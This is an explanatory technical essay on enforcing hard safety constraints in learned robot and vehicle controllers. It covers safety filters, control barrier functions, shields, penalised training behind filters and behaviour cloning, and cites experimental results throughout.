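# Building Hard Safety Constraints into Learned Policies and Safety Critics

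## What is a hard constraint, and how can its cost move from each decision to training?

Safe control is the study of how to keep autonomous machines, such as cars, drones and robot arms, out of conditions their designers have prohibited. In one long-standing approach, a controller proposes an action while the machine runs, and a second process checks it and replaces it if it is dangerous. When the controller is a neural network, as it often is now, engineers can also train it to satisfy the constraint, so that the machine needs less checking, or none, while it runs.

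Both approaches use the same terms. The *state* is everything about the machine and its surroundings that affects what happens next; for a car approaching an obstacle, that is its speed and its distance from the obstacle. An *action* is what the controller can set, here the acceleration. A *policy* is the function that maps states, or sensor readings, to actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy" interchangeably with "feedback controller". A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise the expected total reward over a run, or *episode*. This procedure does not rule out a dangerous action that increases that total. Schoellig and colleagues' table of the guarantees that come with each family of methods lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model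 of the system.

### Every run, or the average run

A hard constraint demands a failure probability of exactly zero. An expected-cost constraint demands less. It assigns a cost c to each violation and caps the average total:

E[ c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use the second kind. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and gives a practical reason for this one's popularity: the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the two into a single score, with a multiplier on the cost, and train as usual.

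Suppose each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget d is 0.01 per episode. A policy can then meet its constraint and still commit about 10,000 violations in a million episodes. The budget does not determine how these violations are distributed, so there could be one in each of 10,000 episodes or a hundred in each of 100 episodes. If one episode in a hundred starts on an icy road, the policy could commit one violation in every icy episode and stay within budget.

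The two kinds of constraint are linked because the chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so a cap on the expected number also caps the chance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to design a cost. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1), so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If training keeps the expected undiscounted total at or below zero, the chance of failure is at most δ. The converse does not hold. A policy that fails in one episode out of 200, but spends ten steps in the unsafe region each time it fails, has a failure probability of 0.005 and an expected count of 0.05. It would meet a 1% limit on the probability but break a 0.01 limit on the count.

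With a budget of zero, a constraint on average cost is in theory equivalent to a hard constraint. Costs are never negative, so if the average is zero, the total must be zero on every run (strictly, with probability one). In practice the two constraints still differ, because training estimates the average from a sample of runs. Even a million episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about three in a million. Counting runs without violations therefore cannot establish a hard constraint, which requires an argument about how the system behaves in every state it can reach.

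### The safe set, and a car that has to stop

Such an argument must show more than that the present state is acceptable, because an action that violates no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

A car travelling at speed v towards a wall at distance d, with brakes that can slow it by b metres per second every second, needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², that is 40 m. A car doing 20 m/s at 30 m from the wall has not crashed yet, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The *safe set* is the collection of states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever. For this car, it is every combination of speed and distance with d ≥ v²/2b, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance required. Wang, Cohen and colleagues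 (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the same effect for a model car on a race track, where the safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed rises.

A *safety filter* keeps the car inside this set by checking where a proposed action would leave it. Suppose the controller acts every tenth of a second and the car is 42.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s. If it coasts, it will be 40.5 m away and need 40 m to stop, so the filter allows the action. If it accelerates at 3 m/s², it will be 40.49 m away and need 41.21 m, so the filter blocks the action. At exactly 40 m and 20 m/s, the filter allows only full braking, which keeps the car inside the set. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 19.5 m/s and has 38.025 m left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

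Wang and colleagues divide any such filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set (here, braking), a monitor that checks the proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The guarantee holds only if the system starts inside that set and the monitor's model of the brakes is accurate.

### What the online methods compute

A formula gives the safe set for the car, but nobody has one for most machines. The main families of filter differ in what they use instead.

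To build the table that a *shield* uses, engineers write a formal specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. It starts with the set of forbidden states, adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states are safe. Some shields instead work with probabilities and allow a small risk, so they do not enforce a hard constraint. In the software presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), the model checker stores a risk for every pair of state and action before training starts. At run time, the shield only translates the current observation into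 a state of the model and looks up which actions fall within the risk threshold.

A shield therefore does most of its computation before the decision, without any learning. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the safe set of a continuous system on a grid, does much the same. But the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two-number state needs 10,000 entries, a five-number vehicle model needs ten billion, and a simulated humanoid with a 45-number state would need 10⁹⁰.

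A *control barrier function*, or CBF, replaces the table with a function h that is non-negative on the states to keep. The filter limits how fast h may fall: the rate of change of h must stay above −αh, where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. Among the actions that satisfy this, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposal. That is a projection, and for many systems it is a small quadratic program, quick enough to solve in real time. For the car, h = d − v²/2b is the spare distance, and the condition works out as

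acceleration ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With 5 m to spare at 20 m/s and α = 1 per second, the car must brake at 3.75 m/s², whereas the one-step check above would still let it accelerate. When h reaches zero, the car must brake fully. A larger α postpones the intervention and makes it more abrupt. Once someone has found h, each decision takes little computation, but Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal method for finding it.

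*Model predictive control* (MPC) prepares less in advance and computes more at each step. In the safety-filter version that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the optimiser searches for a sequence of future actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposal, every predicted state must satisfy the constraints, and the last state must be in a small region already known to be safe. If the proposal fits into such a sequence, it passes unchanged. The filter has to solve this problem at every step, and it is again a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear but harder if they are nonlinear.

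The last family simulates one fixed *backup controller*. The filter predicts what happens if the machine takes the proposed action for one interval and then switches to, say, full braking. If the machine would reach a safe resting state without failing on the way, the filter allows the action. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) timed three filters built around backup controllers in two simulated driving and navigation tasks in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. Average times ranged from 1.3 milliseconds per decision for a single rollout to 27.9 milliseconds for a CBF that treats the whole backup trajectory as a set of constraints. The 27.9-millisecond average came from a highway scenario with 50 milliseconds between updates, so the filter used more than half the available time.

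### Amortization

A controller that solves an optimisation at every step is solving nearly the same problem over and over. Amortization exploits the resemblance. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from a family of problems indexed by a context x, each with an objective f and a solution

y\*(x) = the y that minimises f(y; x)

In control, x is the state and y the action. The function y\* that takes each case to its answer is the solution map. An amortized method picks a distribution p(x) over the cases it expects to meet, and fits a network ŷ to the solution map by minimising an average over that distribution. The average can be of the squared distance between the network's answer and the true one,

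E over x ~ p(x) of ‖ŷ(x) − y\*(x)‖²

or of the objective itself, f(ŷ(x); x), which avoids computing the true answers. *Distillation*, training a network to reproduce another controller's behaviour, is the squared-distance version with that controller supplying y\*.

Training a policy in advance can make each decision much faster. On a simulated humanoid with 17 joint torques to set, Amos compared a trained policy with a general-purpose gradient optimiser that searched for the best action from scratch in each state. The policy was about 1,000 times faster, and about 700 times faster on a variant that planned three steps ahead. A solver built specially for control would have narrowed the gap, but probably not closed it.

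One feature of the definition that matters for hard constraints is that y can take any value, so the designer has to convert the constraint into something else, such as a penalty in f or a correction to the output. Amos gives an example in which the answer must lie on the surface of a sphere, and rescales the network's output to unit length. This correction is exact and takes almost no computation, but a robot's safe set rarely allows one so simple.

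The training objective is also an average, so it weights errors on each kind of case by how often that case appears under p(x). Suppose that one training state in 10,000 lies close to the edge of the car's safe set, and that the network's braking there is wrong by 1 m/s². This adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error, exactly as much as an error of 0.01 m/s² in every state. The small error everywhere is nearly harmless, but the large error near the edge may send the car into the wall, because a car that brakes slightly late there can't brake hard enough to recover. A low average error therefore doesn't ensure that a hard constraint holds in every state the machine can reach.

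Training on more data near the constraint boundary helps, as does weighting those states more heavily in the loss, but these methods improve average performance without guaranteeing that the constraint holds in every state. Amos warns that amortized models can struggle badly to generalise, and suggests that where answers are quick to check, the bad ones can be flagged and those cases handed to a conventional solver. The main choice in the designs that follow is whether to keep such a check at run time, and what kind.

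### Three designs

The simplest design runs the network alone. Each decision takes one forward pass of fixed duration, whereas an optimiser may take longer on a hard case. Schoellig and colleagues give speed and constant run time as the main reasons for replacing MPC with a network that imitates it, though they count only a few applications on real hardware. Nothing in the running system checks whether an action is safe, so any assurance has to come from analysis or testing before deployment.

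Another design adds a learned check. A *safety critic* is a network that predicts the chance of future failure, or the smallest margin from failure that lies ahead. When the prediction crosses a threshold, a *recovery policy*, also learned, takes over and steers back to safety. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) defines the critic V by an equation that links each state to the next:

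V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the margin at this moment and f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. The value V is the worst margin still to come if the machine does its best from now on. For the car in its safe set, V is the spare distance d − v²/2b, which also served as the barrier function. The task policy acts while V is positive, and the recovery policy acts otherwise. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies a learned critic and fallback of this sort to a robot hand. At run time the machine computes two forward passes and a comparison, plus a third pass when the recovery policy takes control. This takes little compute, but the critic is itself an amortized solution, and its training data is sparse in places.

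The most conservative design passes the network's actions through a verified filter, which can be a shield, a proven barrier function, or a rollout of a backup controller that engineers have analysed. Each decision then requires both a forward pass and the full check. A rollout must run even when it doesn't change the action, so training the network well makes the filter intervene less often but doesn't reduce the computation it needs. This design saves computation when the network replaces a planner that needs much more computation than the check.

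### Four costs

Comparing these designs requires separating four costs. The first, *decision cost*, is the computation spent on the constraint each time the agent acts, which Kim and colleagues measured in milliseconds. The second, *training cost*, is the computation and data spent before deployment so that the policy respects the constraint. Training cost can be the larger of the two. Amos warns that training an amortized model often takes more computation than solving the original problems directly.

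*Performance cost* is the task reward lost because the constraint rules out actions or because training for it harms other abilities. It can differ widely between filters that enforce the same constraint. In one task, Kim and colleagues tested three filters on a robot that had to get down a narrow hallway past a moving obstacle. All three used the same backup manoeuvre, a retreat into a side pocket. The gatekeeper filter, which searches for the latest moment at which the robot could still switch to the backup, left the task controller in charge on 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal. The single-rollout filter left the task controller in charge on 55.3% of steps and the CBF filter on 28.8%. With either of these, the robot kept retreating and never reached its goal.

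*Assurance cost* is the effort needed to establish that the constraint will hold. A shield's run-time lookup takes almost no compute, but someone first has to write a simplified model in a specialist language and make sure that it omits nothing relevant to safety. Pranger and Könighofer regard that modelling as the main remaining obstacle to using shields, and their tool still handles only small state spaces. A bare network needs no such model to run, but evidence that it is safe in every reachable state may be very hard to get.

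These distinctions bear on the broader claim that following values adds less overhead as an agent becomes more capable. On this view, a capable enough agent learns its constraints once, in training, and then follows them with almost no overhead.

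## Does a policy trained behind a safety filter stay safe when the filter is removed?

The simplest way to try to move a constraint into a network is to run the filter throughout training and then switch it off. The filter's effect on the reward often leads the policy to behave unsafely afterwards, even though it experienced only safe behaviour during training.

### The filtered decision process

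Reinforcement learning's formal model of a task is the *Markov decision process*, in which action a in state s earns a reward r(s, a) and sets the probabilities of the next state. A filter φ adds one step. The policy proposes a, and the machine executes φ(s, a), which is either a itself or a safe replacement. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat the filter as part of the environment. In the resulting *filtered decision process*, the agent receives

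reward for proposing a in state s = r(s, φ(s, a))

and the next state likewise depends on φ(s, a). The learning algorithm needs no changes. It faces an ordinary environment in which no action happens to cause a failure.

Oh and colleagues prove a theorem about this process, assuming that every training run starts in the safe set, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. They also assume a perfect filter, which keeps the system in the safe set whatever the policy proposes and passes every safe action unchanged. Such a filter must therefore use the largest possible safe set, not a cautious approximation of it.

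Under these conditions, no training run leaves the safe set, even at the start, when the policy acts at random. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. If training finds a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then that policy, deployed with the same filter, is also within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy could achieve.

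This last part follows because a perfect filter leaves safe actions alone, so the actions that can come out of it are exactly the safe ones. In every state, choosing the best proposal is then the same problem as choosing the best safe action, and the two problems have the same optimal value. A perfect filter therefore doesn't reduce performance any more than the constraint itself does. An overcautious filter can reduce it much more, like the two in Kim and colleagues' hallway that kept the robot from ever reaching its goal.

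Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One of their filters simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy and allowed an action only if the car could still come to rest. With this filter, the car had no violations in either task over five training runs, and final returns matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. The filter was not perfect in the theorem's sense, because a better fallback might have rescued the car from more states, but it was permissive enough for agents to reach those returns. Training the fallback took two million steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the two tasks, though engineers can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same dynamics and the same definition of failure.

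The theorem covers the policy and the filter together. It implies nothing about how the policy behaves alone.

### Why restraint earns nothing

Suppose the policy makes an unsafe proposal a, and the filter replaces it with φ(s, a). Had the policy proposed φ(s, a) in the first place, the filter would have passed it unchanged. The machine does the same thing in both cases, so the reward and the next state are the same. If Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from proposing a in state s and following the policy afterwards, then

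Q(s, a) = Q(s, φ(s, a))

A policy can therefore be optimal behind the filter and still propose unsafe actions, as long as the filter corrects each one to the best safe action. The reward does not penalize the policy for proposing them.

In the car example from the previous section, the filter allows only full braking when the car is 40 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. A policy that proposes braking and one that proposes coasting therefore both stop at the wall and collect the same reward. Without the filter, the coasting car hits the wall at 20 m/s, two seconds from that point.

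The action a network proposes in such a state depends partly on chance and partly on what it learned in nearby states. If the task rewards speed, the network will have learned to accelerate at 45 m, where the filter still permits it. Networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it will probably propose a similar action at 40 m, and the filtered reward does not correct this.

Researchers have known about the problem since early work on shields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to handle a rejected action: give it a negative reward, or give it the reward of the action that replaced it. If the rejected action gets the replacement's reward, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

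This indifference holds only between a proposed action and its own correction. A filter that projects onto the nearest safe action often returns the best action available to an agent that is pushing against a constraint. A filter that hands control to a backup controller may instead bring the agent to a full stop when it approaches slightly too fast. The stop loses task reward, so the agent has a reason to avoid triggering it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses such losses in a competitive game for robots, where an opponent can exploit needless overrides. The task policies train with the filter they will have at deployment and learn to "cooperate with the filter". But training does not teach a policy to avoid overrides that lose no reward, and those are the ones that matter when someone removes the filter.

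### Penalising the correction

The natural remedy is to penalise unsafe proposals during training, so that each earns less than its correction. In theory, any penalty works, however small. If a policy sometimes makes unsafe proposals, replacing each with its correction leaves the machine's behaviour and the task reward unchanged but avoids the penalty. So a policy that keeps making unsafe proposals cannot be optimal, and the policy that is optimal under the penalty gives up no task reward. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) give a version of this argument in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They add that in practice the size of the penalty affects the result, and that nothing guarantees that the trained policy always proposes safe actions.

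Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a filter and a penalty with the aim of discarding the filter after training. Their basic example is a robot on a plane that sets its velocity v directly. The barrier function h is its distance from the nearest obstacle or wall, and n is the gradient of h, a vector pointing directly away from that obstacle. For this robot, the control barrier condition is

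n·v ≥ −αh

When a proposed velocity breaks this condition, the filter adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle:

v_safe = v + (−αh − n·v) n / ‖n‖²

This is the exact solution of the filter's quadratic program. With a single linear constraint, a few arithmetic operations replace the solver, a considerable saving when training runs 4,096 simulated robots at once. The simulator executes v_safe, and the training code adds a penalty based on the original proposal:

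r_cbf = min(n·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

Both terms are zero when the proposal is already safe. The min term falls in proportion to how far the proposal breaks the condition. The exponential term falls with the size of the correction but never goes below −1, which keeps it from outweighing the rest of the reward.

Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from an obstacle, α is 1 per second, and the policy proposes driving straight at the obstacle at 1 m/s. The condition allows an approach speed of at most 0.2 m/s, so the filter removes 0.8 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. With σ = 0.5 m/s, the value used in the navigation task, the penalty is −0.8 − 0.92 = −1.72. Yang and colleagues multiply it by 100, so the agent loses 172 points on this step. It gains at most 20 points per step for progress towards the goal, and one more for reaching it.

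The training filter is itself slightly approximate. The barrier condition belongs to continuous time, whereas a simulator moves in steps of length Δt, and during a step the true h can curve away from its straight-line prediction. Yang and colleagues bound the effect. After k steps, h is at least

(1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest prediction error in a single step. The subtracted term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, and they regard steps of 0.01 seconds or less as short enough. For any fixed step, though, the bound allows the robot to stray slightly over the boundary.

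### What remains without the filter

To separate the effects of the filter and the penalty, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the navigation policy and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
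| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone was nearly faultless while the filter was on, but once it was removed, the policy did worse than one trained the ordinary way. This is probably because the ordinary reward subtracts a point for each collision, and nothing else in the reward discourages collisions. An agent trained without a filter hit things and lost points for it. The filter prevented those collisions, so the agent trained behind it didn't get the penalties that would have taught it to avoid them.

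The penalty accounts for almost all of the recovery. In tests without the filter, training with the penalty alone gave a 91.9% success rate, and training with both the penalty and the filter gave 92.7%. That difference of eight runs in 1,000 could easily be chance. When the experimenters added random noise to the robot's motion, the gap was wider, with 87.6% success for the penalty alone and 91.7% for the combination. This gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test environments, though another round of training might have given a different gap. The filter's benefits were clearer during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

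Success means reaching the goal within the time limit, so these percentages are not violation rates. A robot can fail by running out of time as well as by crashing. Even so, removing the filter from the best policy raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy was far from having learned the filter's behavior well enough to meet a hard constraint.

Yang and colleagues also ran policies on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, without any filter. The robot walked through an obstacle course, steering around obstacles even when the velocity command pointed at them, and then climbed steps built from wooden pallets. Indoors, it climbed stairs with 0.3 m risers, but it caught its feet and stumbled on them when running a policy trained without the barrier terms. Outdoors, it climbed two kinds of concrete stairs. These few demonstrations were reported without a trial count or failure rate, so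 they don't show how reliably the robot can do these things. The stair training also included a modified reward for foot clearance and a penalty on foot forces, which may explain part of the improvement.

The stair example does show a good reason to drop the filter. The barrier function there is the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, which is available in simulation. The real robot climbed without perceiving the terrain, relying on its sense of its own joints and motion, so it could not have evaluated the filter's condition.

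### How large the penalty has to be

In theory, any positive penalty is enough. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested several penalties on a simulated quadrotor drone, using a model predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and could earn up to 250 points for staying close to the path. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so tracking the path perfectly would have broken the constraint.

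Training changed in three ways. The filter corrected the drone's actions, the reward fell in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every episode began from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. This last change, the safe reset, implemented the theorem's condition about safe starts by drawing random starting states until the filter's optimisation had a solution.

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without it |
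|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The weight that gave the best filtered flight produced a policy that could barely fly without the filter. Its unfiltered return of 31.2 is what a drone would earn by staying about a metre off the path throughout. At weight 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, but the unfiltered returns varied much more, with a standard deviation of 50.0 against 14.0. At weight 100, the policy's return was about 12 points lower than that of the best filtered policy.

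Exploration is probably part of the reason a larger penalty reduces performance, even though the best penalised policy loses nothing in theory. During training the algorithm adds random variation to its actions, and near the safety boundary that variation often takes the agent across it. A heavily penalised agent therefore does better by staying away from the boundary, even when the best safe path runs along it.

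Without the filter, every policy in the study broke the constraints, including those that recovered the return and those trained with penalty weights of 10 and 100. Larger penalties did lead to fewer violations. With the filter on, there were no violations during evaluation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that users should keep the filter even after penalised training.

Training with the filter did improve how well the policy performed with the filter on. Under those conditions, a policy trained in the ordinary way scored 200.2, and the best penalised policy scored about 7% higher. In five flights each on a real Crazyflie drone, also with the filter on, training with the filter raised the average return from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. Ordinary training with a penalty for actual violations came close, at 311.7. In simulation, each training step took about five times as long with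 the filter, but the drone needed less experience to fly well, which partly offset the extra time.

Other experiments make the penalty look less dependable. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out, among other things, whether agents come to depend on a filter. Their answer was "sometimes". The following success rates come from one algorithm paired with a filter that switches to a backup controller:

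- In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, success fell from 92% with the filter to 34% without it. When training penalised interventions, it fell from 73% to 46%.
- In a three-dimensional version, penalised agents did as well without the filter (92%) as with it (89%). Unpenalised agents managed only 50% with it and 44% without.
- On a pendulum that had to stay upright, every agent succeeded with or without the filter, and with or without the penalty.

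The pendulum task already rewards safe behaviour, since leaning over is both dangerous and unrewarded. In the docking tasks, whether an agent needed the filter varied with the random seed, even when training was otherwise identical. The penalty there was also only 0.001 points for each step on which the filter intervened. An agent that needed correcting on all 1,000 steps of an episode would have lost one point, as much as it could earn by docking.

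Across their experiments, the agents that did consistently well without a filter were trained without one and penalized for real violations. This agrees with the 91.9% for penalty-only training in CBF-RL. The method is a problem for training on real hardware because the agent has to commit the violations.

A large penalty can fail as well. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a version of the game Snake in which they had to pass dangerously close to a rival. Some received −100 for every action the shield blocked. In 1,000 games played without the shield, every agent trained with a shield did worse than the agent trained without one. The paper suggests this is because the shield blocks moves that could lead to a collision later, so the penalty falls on these early moves and not on those that immediately cause a crash.

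### Projection in the environment or in the policy

So far the filter has been part of the environment, but engineers can instead make the projection the last layer of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares the two arrangements. Both use a *critic*, here a network that estimates the expected return of an action, and adjust the policy to raise that estimate. The critic scores the policy's raw proposal when the projection is in the environment, but only the corrected action when the projection is in the policy. In the second case, the training algorithm differentiates through the projection to work out how to change the proposal.

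The best achievable return is the same in both cases, as Markgraf and colleagues prove, but the gradients differ. Suppose an action has two components and is safe if the first is at most 1. The filter changes both (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), an effect that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*.

When the projection is in the environment, an accurate critic gives both proposals the same score, so the score's gradient with respect to the first component is zero. When the projection is in the policy, the critic receives only safe actions, but changing the first component from 3 to 2 doesn't change the projection's output. The corresponding derivative is therefore zero, and the matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, loses rank. Either way, training can still improve the second component but has no signal to bring the first back towards 1. At a corner where two constraints apply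 at once, the gradient through the projection can vanish altogether.

A policy trained behind a filter gets the same return whether it proposes an unsafe action or the filter's correction of that action. Its proposals can therefore stay unsafe even where the task favours a safe action. In a simulated quadrotor task, the best action often lay well inside the safe set, but the policy still settled on proposals outside it because it could not cross the flat region of equal returns to find the better action.

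The environment arrangement is less affected because its critic is imperfect. A learned critic is never exactly flat, and its errors may leave enough slope to follow, whereas the zero in the projection's derivative is exact. Markgraf and colleagues found this effect for algorithms with deterministic policies. On the quadrotor, the average return was −49.4 with the projection in the environment and −66.3 with it in the policy, where several training runs never converged. For one common class of algorithms with random policies, the two arrangements produce identical updates.

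A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and the corrected one restores the missing slope. A constant penalty lowers the whole unsafe region by the same amount, so the region stays flat. This may be one reason the constant penalty worked so unevenly in the docking experiments, but it can't explain the Snake result, because the actions there are a few discrete moves.

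With the projection in the environment and a penalty weight of 2, interventions on the quadrotor fell from 194 to 46 per episode and the return improved to −42.8. With the projection in the policy, a penalty on the reward can't correct the projection's derivative, so the designer has to add a term that bypasses it. One option penalises each proposal directly for its distance from the safe set, which can pull proposals to the boundary but no further. Markgraf and colleagues' alternative is a second critic that predicts all future penalties, which can pull proposals into the interior. With the better of the two remedies, the policy arrangement always did at least as well as the penalised environment arrangement, but it took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The policy arrangement also keeps the projection in the deployed network, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for each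 decision unless someone then removes the projection.

The filter's interventions show how often the policy proposed unsafe actions, but they are only an indirect guide to how it behaves without the filter. Their frequency can depend heavily on the algorithm. On a pendulum task with no penalty, one algorithm needed 0.01 interventions per episode and another needed 170. Evidently, a task that rewards safe behaviour does not always teach the policy to propose safe actions.

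The penalty can also lower the return. In a task of running a building's battery and heat pump, a penalty weight of 1 cut interventions from 17.2 per episode to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In a navigation task with an obstacle always between the start and the goal, a weight of 2 raised interventions from 83.9 to 97.5 and lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of balancing task performance against safety when they conflict. In the navigation task, the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in an unfiltered action is enough to cause a collision.

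## Is copying safe actions enough to make a policy safe?

When a safety filter corrects a policy's actions, an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as its correction. Engineers can avoid this problem by recording what a safe controller, the *expert*, does in each state and training a network to output the same action. The simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, minimises the average squared difference between the network's actions and the expert's over the recorded runs. A cloned policy can match a safe expert closely in every recorded state and still break the constraint often, because its errors take it into states that aren't in the recordings.

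### How small errors accumulate

In control, a mistake can affect later steps because each action helps determine the next state, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a wrong answer on one example has no effect on the next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss. Suppose a run lasts T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. At each step, the chance of a first mistake is at most ε. The policy may then be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the run, which adds a loss of at most T. Over T steps, the expected extra loss is therefore at most T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 100, whereas it would be 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later states.

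Recording more data from the same expert may not help. Ross and colleagues used a human player's laps to train a policy to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space. Adding more of the player's laps didn't reduce the policy's falls per lap, because the player's laps were all much alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake.

With a hard constraint, some of the states missing from the demonstrations have no safe action. If a cloned policy lets the braking car get even a metre inside its stopping distance, no action the expert could label would stop it in time.

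Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, measured this effect on a very simple system, a point on a plane where each action is a displacement. The point had to get past a circular obstacle of radius 1.5. The expert was a neural network trained on simulated runs with a penalty for entering the obstacle, and it never entered the obstacle in 500 test runs. A twelve-term formula fitted to the expert's actions entered it in 60.8% of the runs, even though the formula's error was at most 0.08 in the states the expert visited. The error rose to as much as 0.35 in the states the formula itself reached, and the expert's path passed within about 0.02 of the obstacle, which left almost no room for error.

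A policy with the same twelve terms entered the obstacle in one run out of 500 when it was trained on simulated runs with the obstacle penalty instead of on the expert's actions. The formula's simplicity was therefore not the main problem.

How fast errors grow in theory depends on the kind of action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the clone's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to T rather than T² if the network can represent a deterministic expert exactly and training maximises the probability it gives to the expert's actions. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that such results require the clone to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible for chess moves but not for steering angles. It proves that for continuous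 actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. This worst case doesn't arise when the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the state space, and Foster and colleagues found no deterioration with longer runs on a simulated walking robot.

### Labelling the learner's own states

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues. Training starts with ordinary cloning. The clone then controls the machine, and the expert labels each state the clone reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. A new clone is trained on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, each round added one lap, about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. Language-model agents have the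 same problem with states their own actions lead to, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) examines the method for them.

The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, plus a constant, where ε is the error on the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But at the edge of a safe set, one wrong action can make failure unavoidable, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for plain cloning.

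DAgger also requires the unfinished policy to drive, which means collisions on real hardware. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated rounds aren't always necessary. If the expert reliably recovers from disturbances, adding random noise to its actions during recording produces enough examples of recovery to prevent the exponential growth. However, noise is risky near a boundary, because an expert that clears an obstacle by 0.02 could hit it if the noise is too large.

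### One imitation step, then several safety steps

Better data makes a clone's errors smaller, but doesn't make them more likely to fall on the safe side. Suppose the car must brake at no less than 4 m/s², and the expert brakes at exactly 4. A clone that brakes at 3.8 has the same squared error as one that brakes at 4.2, but only the second is safe. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, found that this matters most near the limits of a car's handling, where a small deviation in a fast, tight turn was enough to break the constraint. They added a learned estimate of safety to the imitation loss. With it, a policy driving from camera images completed 50 simulated laps in a row, while plain cloning never got beyond ten. The policy's laps took 5.67 seconds, compared with 4.81 for the expert.

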